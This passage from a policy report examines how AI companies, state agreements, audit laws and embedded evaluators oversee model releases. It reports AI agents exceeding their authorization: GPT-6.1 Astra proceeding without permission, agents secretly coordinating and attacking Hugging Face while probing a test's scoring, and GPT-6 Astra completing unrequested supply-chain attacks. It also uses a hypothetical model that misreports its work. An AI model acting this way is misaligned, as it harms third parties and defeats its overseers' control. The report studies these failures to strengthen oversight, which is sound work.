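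OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning internally. It promises to publish its own reasons for each major deployment, but it could do so without revealing that the group had advised against deploying. The group's job is to assess the framework's tracked categories and the remaining risk of severe harm, so a model's honesty falls within that job only when dishonesty could contribute to such harm. Jain's statement about GPT-6.1 Astra, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, does not mention whether the group was consulted or who made the decision.

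OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California lets the Safety and Security Committee halt a release, even for reasons that appear in no framework. OpenAI's framework also lets the committee review decisions and demand reports from the executives. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, and its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee does not regularly publish its decisions.

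### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Few other companies describe an executive whose job is to manage these risks. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on this point, and the median was 0%. Anthropic's scored 75%, and no other scored above 25%. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive the power to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to deploy it. Before deploying a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, became the Responsible Scaling Officer that month. He has the expertise and standing to stop a launch, but he also has a large financial stake in the company.

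The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outside trustees who own no shares in Anthropic. It had five members when Anthropic announced it in 2023. The trust elects some of the company's directors, eventually a majority, and the board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This lets the trustees act on any concern, including one outside the framework, but only slowly. They cannot veto a release, and if they objected to one that was days away, they could do little more than call the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

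At Google DeepMind, committees of senior staff can stop a release. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, a model that had reached a threshold could go into general release only if a governance body found its safety case adequate. The bodies it named included an AGI Safety Council, led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg, and a Responsibility and Safety Council. The second also reviews projects against Google's AI Principles, which are much broader than the framework.

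| Body | Power over a release | Answers to | Can it apply criteria outside the framework? | Are its decisions published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises | OpenAI's executives | Only as far as they affect severe harm | Not directly; OpenAI gives reasons for major deployments |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Approves safety-related actions and can halt a release | The nonprofit's board | Yes, on safety and security | Not regularly |
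| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 policy) | Approves, with the chief executive | The chief executive and the board | Mainly applies the policy, but can decide related deployment questions | Partly, through published reports on models |
| Anthropic's board | Can overrule the executives | Shareholders, including the trust | Yes | Not regularly |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None directly; elects directors | No outside body supervises it routinely | Yes, through the directors it elects | It announces appointments |
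| Google DeepMind's councils | Approve safety cases | Google's management | Yes, at least under the AI Principles | Not regularly |

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview showed that the company has used criteria outside its policy. But only OpenAI has promised a state government that its committee will keep the power to halt releases.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a business to raise money. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of that business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had a say in the plan because they supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents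 a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

After the two offices intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with California, and the next day Jennings announced that Delaware would not object to the restructuring. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions he had secured ensured that "safety will be prioritized".

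The text of the California agreement, California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), contains four main terms on safety decisions:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays part of the nonprofit. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
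- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors.

Delaware obtained largely the same commitments. The third term is the important one for unpublished criteria. Such a committee at Larkfield could stop Wren for misreporting its work even if Wren had passed every test in the framework. The committee would not have to publish its reasons or write the criterion down beforehand.

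#### What a state could enforce

The California agreement meets more of the conditions for enforcement than a safety framework does. The attorney general is a party to it and can take a dispute to San Francisco Superior Court, whose jurisdiction OpenAI accepted. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his written consent, but it can rewrite its Preparedness Framework on its own. He also receives some evidence, because OpenAI must promptly give him the contract that sets out the committee's approval right and make its senior staff available to meet his office every quarter.

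The agreement sets no fine, so a judge would have to choose a remedy, such as an order to restore the committee's powers. Customers, employees and competitors are not parties to the agreement and probably could not sue under it. Delaware's attorney general could act separately, under her authority over charities and the conditions she attached to the restructuring.

California would have a strong case if OpenAI's executives released a model after the committee had told them to stop, because OpenAI promised that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases. The case would be much weaker if the committee had approved the same model after a careless review, since OpenAI did not promise that the committee would use its authority well. The state could still argue that directors had considered profits when they should have considered only the mission, but it would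 need emails or testimony to prove what had influenced them.

It is also unclear which decisions concern "safety and security", because the agreement doesn't define the phrase. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, tended to go ahead without permission but was also less likely to give up on difficult work. If OpenAI treats the balance between these tendencies as a safety issue, its directors must ignore the revenue at stake and the committee's approval right applies. If OpenAI treats it as a question of product quality, the directors can consider revenue and the right may not apply. The contract between the nonprofit and the company may settle this, but it is not public.

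OpenAI could also weaken the committee without abolishing its veto. The nonprofit must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the agreement doesn't specify how much notice or require the state's consent. A change in the committee's staff or in how early it sees test results might not count as a change to its authority, even though a committee that learns about a problem on the morning of a launch will find its veto harder to use than one that has studied the model for a month.

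### The first year of the agreements

The best evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's requests for more information had delayed releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

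This suggests the veto is more than a formality. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, had expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, or whether those models failed a published or an unpublished criterion. The lack of pushback could mean that the executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they strongly opposed.

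Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can supervise the company properly. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them. When a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about research, so his remark doesn't prove that he would leave oversight to the company. But a few part-time directors would struggle to check a large safety department's work without their own staff.

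The attack on Hugging Face increased these doubts. On 27 June, about two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop the test. They resumed cybersecurity testing on 7 July, three days after agents crashed an internal server. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these events. The committee later oversaw OpenAI's investigation. Its power to halt releases would not by itself have stopped the attack, because the attack happened during testing. To stop it, the committee would have needed to know about the earlier escapes and use its broader authority over how OpenAI develops models.

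Critics also object that nearly the same people run the nonprofit and the company. OpenAI had promised to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, and on 9 September 2026 it chose Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October, notes that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. It also accuses the boards of tolerating conflicts of interest, and puts Altman's personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion.

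Nine of the eleven people who oversee the committee are also directors of the company that would lose sales if the committee blocked a valuable product. This overlap does not necessarily make them ignore safety, and directors who know the business well may ask better questions. The rule that they may consider only the mission is meant to deal with this conflict of interest, but it is hard to check what they considered.

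EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California civic groups, wants the state to reconsider the agreement. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition asked Bonta in May 2026 to examine whether the nonprofit's governance protected it from conflicts of interest. It argued that evidence from the Musk trial suggested OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta's office. That could matter legally, because he agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete. The coalition has an interest in the outcome, and nobody appears to have tested its claim in court. California's November lawsuit rests on other grounds, and no state appears to have sued to enforce the 2025 agreements.

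### How a breach could come to light from inside

A company can break its framework without its board knowing, so someone in the company has to notice the breach and tell a person who can act on it. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first disputed this and then confirmed it. The public learned of the bypass more than a year after it happened, and only because a former employee spoke up.

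In 2024 OpenAI stopped using exit agreements under which departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if an employee's complaint about a breach of the framework proves justified. Anthropic let staff report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer under its 2024 policy, and promised a way to take complaints about the officer to the board.

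Internal reporting channels work well if a breach was accidental or a manager hid it from the executives. They help less if the chief executive approved the breach, since the investigators probably work for that executive. To address this, SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel and report what comes through it to their officers and directors at least every quarter. Anyone accused of wrongdoing does not receive the report about them.

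SB 53 also protects some employees who go to the authorities. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) explains that a developer may not stop a "covered employee" from disclosing a danger to public safety or a violation of the law. The statute limits this group to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must be specific and substantial, and must come from a catastrophic risk. The examples below show how this could affect people at Larkfield who report something to the attorney general.

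| Who reports it | What they know | Does SB 53 protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee who tests Wren for catastrophic risk | Larkfield released Wren with filters that stop 90 attacks, not the 95 its framework requires | Yes, since this would violate SB 53 |
| A salesperson | The same | Probably not, but California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations |
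| A contractor who tests Wren | The same | No, because contractors are not employees |
| The employee who tests Wren | Larkfield raised its unpublished limit on unauthorized actions from 2% to 4% | Only if they reasonably believe this creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law, for example by making a public statement false |

The last row shows a serious gap in protection. An employee is the most likely person to reveal a quiet change to an unpublished criterion, but the change may not violate any law that the employee could report. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who tells a journalist. An employee who believes the public should know that Larkfield relaxed its limit may have to choose between staying silent and risking their job.

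Records of overruled recommendations would make some breaches easier to find. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had advised against a release that went ahead, employees could find out by requesting a summary of its recommendations. But those summaries cover only recommendations on capability levels and safeguards, so they don't record what happened to a criterion outside the framework. Some employees may also be able to speak to outside assessors, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "employee discussions and attestation" among its protocols for them.

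### Should companies judge their own releases?

Developers' main arguments for making these decisions themselves are that they can act quickly, employ many of the people who understand the models best, and have all the evidence. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch without having to persuade a regulator or prove that the model would cause severe harm. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who now runs CSET, called taking more time "a good decision" in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). CBS News reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise President Trump on AI, goes further and says the companies should manage any safety risks themselves.

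The case is strongest for decisions that add caution. A developer that holds back a safe model bears much of the loss, though customers also lose a useful product. If it releases a dangerous one, people outside the company may suffer most of the harm, while the company earns the revenue. At OpenAI, the executives approve the framework, appoint the people who assess the model, and decide whether to release it. They also answer to investors who want products to sell. The executives may be sincere about safety and still overrate the evidence in favor of a profitable release.

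Competition makes this harder. Toner describes the leading companies as "locked in a race" and asks whether the public can trust them to treat risks as it would want when "there's a competitor breathing down their neck". In an essay reported in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They added that pausing work on its most capable models in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI did pause despite the competition, but a company that has just been set back by a pause has more reason to avoid another.

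Toner also points out that there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely, which supports both sides. Outsiders need the developer's expertise because they have no established test to apply. But who interprets the evidence matters more when it can be read in several ways.

An independent board may be unable to stop a release, even if it has full legal power to do so. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which then included Toner, dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The dispute was not about whether to release a particular model, but it showed that directors can be forced to reverse a decision they have the legal power to make if staff and investors side with the chief executive.

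### What would make an internal veto credible

Larkfield could make its decisions easier to trust by writing down its release criteria before testing, including those it doesn't plan to publish. It would give a dated copy to a committee of directors who do not manage the company or sit on its customers' boards. If Wren then took unauthorized actions in 15 of 500 runs (3%) and an executive wanted to raise the limit from 2% to 4%, the executive would have to file a written request stating who wanted the change, why the old limit was wrong, and that Wren had already failed. Wren could not go on sale until the committee agreed.

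The committee might well agree. The test may have counted harmless actions as violations, and a rule that allowed no exceptions would force Larkfield to follow the mistaken result. Over time, though, the committee could learn from the log how Larkfield uses exceptions. If Larkfield had granted nine in its last ten launches, all for models that were about to go on sale, the directors could see that the limits had little effect. They could not see this from any single request, since each might have a reasonable explanation.

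Larkfield would also need a rule that whenever the chief executive rejects a recommendation from the safety staff, the recommendation and the reasons for rejecting it go to the committee before launch. Staff would then not have to decide whether the matter was serious enough to take to the committee themselves. The committee would need a few technical staff of its own to check what it received, and Larkfield should not be able to remove a committee member for blocking a release.

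OpenAI already has parts of this system. It documents the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, and its board committee can withhold approval. It could add a log of exceptions without rewriting its agreement with California, and its senior staff could bring the log to their quarterly meetings with the attorney general's office. OpenAI might worry that the entries would become evidence in a lawsuit, or that staff would write them with lawyers in mind. It could reduce the second problem by requiring a few plain facts in each entry, such as the old and new limits, the test result and the dates.

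A log would not stop executives determined to deceive the committee. They could run the tests informally first and write the criterion after learning that Wren would pass. To prevent this, Larkfield would have to record every test run automatically and give the committee direct access to the records.

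## Outside auditors, evaluators and government testers

Directors who doubt what their staff tell them about a model need someone outside the company to check, and so do state officials who suspect that a developer has broken a promise. Since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, developers, legislators and the White House have all promised outside review. They use "evaluator", "assessor" and "auditor" almost interchangeably, although the jobs may be quite different.

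### Testing, auditing and judging the criterion

Suppose Larkfield has a written but unpublished rule that its model Wren may take unauthorized actions in at most 2% of test runs. A tester finds out how Wren behaves, for example by giving it 500 long jobs and counting the violations, while an auditor checks whether Larkfield followed its rule. Neither judges whether 2% is a sensible limit for a model that can open customers' databases, so someone may still have to.

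| Job | What the reviewer needs | Can the reviewer reach an unpublished criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Wren, ideally also without the filters that customers get | A tester can measure Wren without ever learning the limit |
| Auditing compliance | The dated text of the limit, every test result, the record of who approved the release, and private talks with staff | Yes, if Larkfield wrote it down and hands it over |
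| Judging the criterion | The limit, Larkfield's reasons for it, and evidence of the harm that unauthorized actions cause | Only if Larkfield reveals it |

People can easily mistake one kind of review for another. If Larkfield advertises that a respected laboratory tested Wren, customers may assume that the laboratory also confirmed that Larkfield had kept its promises. An auditor could truthfully report that Larkfield had fully followed its rule, even if the rule allowed violations in 40% of runs.

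Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. A tester with access only to the model cannot check, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every use.

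### Why the criterion has to come first

An auditor compares what a company did with what a criterion required. If Larkfield tests Wren, sees a score of 3% and only then decides what it can accept, the auditor has nothing to compare the score with. They can report the score, the date of the decision and who made it, but they cannot usefully say that Wren met Larkfield's standard, because Larkfield could have chosen a standard to fit any score.

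Similarly, if the "bar" in OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was only the executives' judgment at the time, an auditor could confirm that they had made that judgment, but not that the model had missed a standard.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) expects its members to give such opinions only against criteria that are objective and allow reasonably consistent measurement. The report's users must also have access to the criteria, and if only some of them do, the accountant restricts the report to them. An accountant could therefore check Larkfield against a secret limit, but the report would be for Larkfield's board or a regulator, not the public.

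To make such an audit possible, Larkfield could give the auditor its criterion in confidence before testing begins. The document would name the test, the number of runs, what counts as a violation, the decision rule and the people who can change any of these. "At most 2%" would not be enough on its own, because Wren's 15 violations in 500 runs passed or failed depending on how Larkfield read that limit. The auditor would date the document and accept only one version at a time for each model, so that Larkfield could not submit three limits and later pick the one that suited it. Larkfield's systems would automatically copy every test result to the auditor. If the executives raised the limit to 4% after Wren failed, the auditor would have both versions, their dates and the failed test.

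Larkfield could instead file the document with a regulator. A regulator can compare several developers' limits and ask why one tolerates ten times as many violations as another. It can also tell the public whether Larkfield kept to its limit, without revealing the limit itself. But government files can leak, and legislators would have to exempt these from disclosure because journalists can request them. The EU's AI Office can already receive some criteria in confidence. Neither California nor Illinois requires developers to file all their release criteria.

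### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to make developers hire an auditor. The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and it became law in July. Apart from the audit requirement, the Act generally tracks the California and New York laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must have an audit every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

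Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with a list of duties, including following its own safety framework. The audit therefore checks compliance rather than testing the model. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough power to carry out the framework.

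The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it cannot make the fee depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see everything "reasonably necessary" for the job, including the unredacted versions of published documents. If Larkfield blacked out the number in its rule about 95 attacks, its auditor could still see the number.

The auditor would have more trouble getting access to criteria outside the framework. Larkfield could argue that the auditor doesn't need to see its 2% limit on unauthorized actions to check its compliance with a law about catastrophic risk. But the auditor must also describe any material departure from the law's requirements and the reason for it. If Larkfield released Wren with filters that stopped only 90 attacks because Wren had done well on the private scorecard, that reason would belong in the report. The Illinois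 audit is therefore better at exposing a looser criterion that overrode the framework than at exposing a stricter one that blocked a release.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can also ask for the report, but the Act lets the developer redact what it gives them. The state might have to use other investigative powers to see the redacted parts.

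A bad audit would not stop a release, because the auditor reviews the company's past conduct. Larkfield could put Wren on sale in February and receive the auditor's criticism the following January. The attorney general could then seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Congress could override the audit duty before it takes effect by passing the July version of the FRONTIER Act, but the version summarised in November would probably leave the duty in place. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. Illinois will also let developers comply by following a state-approved federal rule on incident reporting, but only if that rule comes with comparable independent audits.

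### California's rules for auditors

California's two bills on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, became law on 9 September 2026. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to join a public register, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work or take on a client in which they have an interest that would compromise their judgment. They also may not assign anyone who worked for the client on the relevant systems during the previous year. An earlier draft of the law also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars the people doing an audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

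AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe whether the client has "implemented and adhered to internal safety standards and protocols" within the audit's scope, and it does not exclude unpublished standards. If Larkfield's limit on unauthorized actions fell within the scope, the auditor would have to say whether Larkfield had kept to it. But the report goes to Larkfield, and this law does not require Larkfield to publish it.

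SB 813 comes closer to having outsiders judge the criterion. By 2028, California must develop a procedure for designating "independent verification organizations", which have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them. Developers may pay these organisations market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. The law doesn't require developers to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A developer might still do so, because a court can treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm caused by a model.

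These laws may matter most as preparation for AI audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### The White House accord and reviewers inside companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

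The accord is voluntary. It encourages companies to partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC story republished by Formosa Deportiva. Under that wording, a company could comply by hiring a laboratory to test its models, without letting anyone check whether it had followed its framework. The story also reports that nobody had settled who would fund the reviewers, what they could see or whom they would report to.

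Anthropic acted first, publishing *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026. The company wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, since some information would help malicious people or competitors. It said it would instead show that information to outsiders, who would publish evidence and conclusions.

Anthropic has given six METR employees hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge without revealing the redacted text. METR cannot access customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The exclusion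 of privileged information could matter for release criteria, because a company might discuss a disputed limit mainly with its lawyers.

Anthropic's other reviewers have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, is to test models and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic plans an intermediate level of access that would let reviewers see more than SecureBio does and publish without approval, subject to redactions.

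OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for narrower pilot projects. Apollo Research will place six people inside the company for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its discoveries. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the METR and Goodfire projects.

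The fourth reviewer, Transluce, comes closer to judging a criterion. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. If OpenAI uses those tests to decide on releases, Transluce could discover that a model can meet a release criterion and still mislead its users.

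OpenAI gives Apollo code, training data and unfinished versions of models, but only for agreed claims, particular models and set periods. It can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has promised not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees may talk to Apollo. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo may publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit how much supporting evidence Apollo includes.

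In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of reviewers but concludes that, because of these limits, the pilots do not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the stronger promise of 12 September. He hopes OpenAI will use them as a step towards fuller access.

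| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Whatever the audit reasonably requires | Summary and redacted report |
| California audit under AB 1405, from 2029 | Developer, if it wants an audit or another law requires one | Usually the developer | Whatever the client provides; the report must list the gaps | Nothing, unless the client publishes the report or another law requires it |
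| White House accord | Developer | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably METR | Nearly what Anthropic's risk staff see | METR's findings, with redactions it can dispute |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR | Less than METR can publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Material for agreed questions | Apollo's conclusions, with limits on the evidence |
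| UK AI Security Institute | Developer and institute agree on testing | UK government | Models before release | Results that the institute publishes |

As publicly described, none of these arrangements lets the reviewer stop a release. A reviewer with a bad finding has to persuade someone with more power, such as the executives, the board or an attorney general. The embedded projects have also had little time to find anything. Transluce announced its six-week pilot on 13 November, so the pilot could not have finished before late December, and Apollo gave no start date for its four-month project.

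### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

METR had already investigated OpenAI once that year. On 26 August, METR, OpenAI and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published reports on the Hugging Face attack. METR called its report a brief independent investigation and focused on what the AI agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together.

About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked rather than steal the answers.

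An outsider who tested only the finished model could not have established any of this. Doing so required evidence of what the agents did during the incident, and OpenAI controlled the environment they worked in. METR also gave the public an account of the agents' reasoning that did not come from OpenAI alone. But its reported findings concern the agents more than the decisions of the staff, who had resumed cybersecurity tests in July after earlier warning signs.

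Those findings do not include an opinion on whether OpenAI complied with its Preparedness Framework. To give one, METR would have had to settle the disputes over "large-scale internal deployment" and the Critical level. It would also have needed records of what the staff knew and who let the tests continue.

METR has since proposed a broader way to investigate incidents. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. It was also investigating break-ins by Anthropic's models. Such an inquiry could uncover an unpublished criterion if an employee mentioned it, even though the investigators were not looking for one.

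### The UK's tests of GPT-6 Astra

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, often before release, but it is not a regulator. It tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model on 3 September, and The Next Web reported some of the results on 28 September.

The institute ran the model in a full simulation with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. It measured how often the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assigned task. These attacks were on software or services that the targets depended on. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

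OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within their authorization had produced the opposite ranking, with Sol going beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never doing so. The results do not necessarily conflict. The institute counted completed attacks, so Sol may have exceeded its authorization more often than the 6.3% rate indicates but lacked the skill to finish. The tests also used different tasks, and the institute may have had an earlier version of Astra.

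The difference still matters to anyone auditing a release criterion. If OpenAI had required a violation rate of at most 2%, Astra would have passed on the company's test and failed badly on the institute's. A developer that files a percentage without naming the test has committed itself to very little. An auditor could also confirm that the developer used the named test correctly without noticing that it missed the behaviour that mattered, so someone also has to judge the test.

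The reported results do not address whether OpenAI met its framework, and the framework sets no limit on unauthorized actions that the institute could have applied. The institute could not have blocked the release either. The press report came 25 days after the launch, too late to help the first customers decide whether to trust the model with their systems.

### Would paid auditors be too lenient?

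A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who causes trouble, and there is good evidence that this affects what auditors report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories usually hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and arranged for others to check their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

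Illinois has adopted only part of that remedy. It forbids fees that depend on the result and requires the lead auditor to sign the report, but Larkfield can still hire someone else next year. The state could reduce the danger by assigning auditors and having a second reviewer repeat a sample of their work. Both steps would be harder for AI than for factory emissions, because so few people can do the work and the second reviewer would need the same sensitive access.

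A similar objection applies to Accenture's role at Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Even if Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, it still has an interest in the success of their joint business, and its evaluators could feel pressure to please an important client.

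Nonprofits that use their own money avoid some of this pressure, and Anthropic has discussed pilots on those terms. But these nonprofits still need the developer to invite them back. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem "as always, is money", because someone has to pay for evaluators to exist.

### Are there enough qualified people?

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that Illinois passed its law about a year and a half before the first audits, which leaves little time to build an auditing profession. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, doubts that six METR employees can keep up with Anthropic's internal documents while also designing their own tests. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level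 access to assess AI risks*, but he called their access a real step.

The California Chamber of Commerce made a related objection to AB 1405. Its representative told legislators that the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent or questionable audits and create distrust (Citizen Portal). Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses rely on.

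The shortage is most serious for testing and for judging criteria, which require people who understand how advanced models can deceive a test. Much of an audit is ordinary record-checking. To learn whether Larkfield raised its limit after Wren failed, an auditor has to compare dates, read approvals and check that no test result is missing. Accountants already do this kind of work, and AB 1405 lets licensed accountants conduct audits under their own professional rules. They would still need technical help to recognise when Larkfield had counted a violation as harmless. Illinois accordingly requires auditors to have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. The Chamber's objection is strongest where a criterion is vague, since two competent auditors could then reach opposite opinions about the same release.

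### Trade secrets and leaks

Developers worry that reviewers will reveal how they train their models. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible. But the details a company most wants to protect, such as how it rewards a model during training, may also explain why the model misbehaves.

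Companies can limit leaks without controlling reviewers' conclusions. Illinois lets a developer keep documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and require confidentiality. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, so readers should at least learn which questions it could not answer. That would make it harder for a developer that redacts too much to claim the review found no problems.

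A developer's fear of leaks can also silence employees. By October, OpenAI had dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which an auditor would need in order to find an unwritten criterion.

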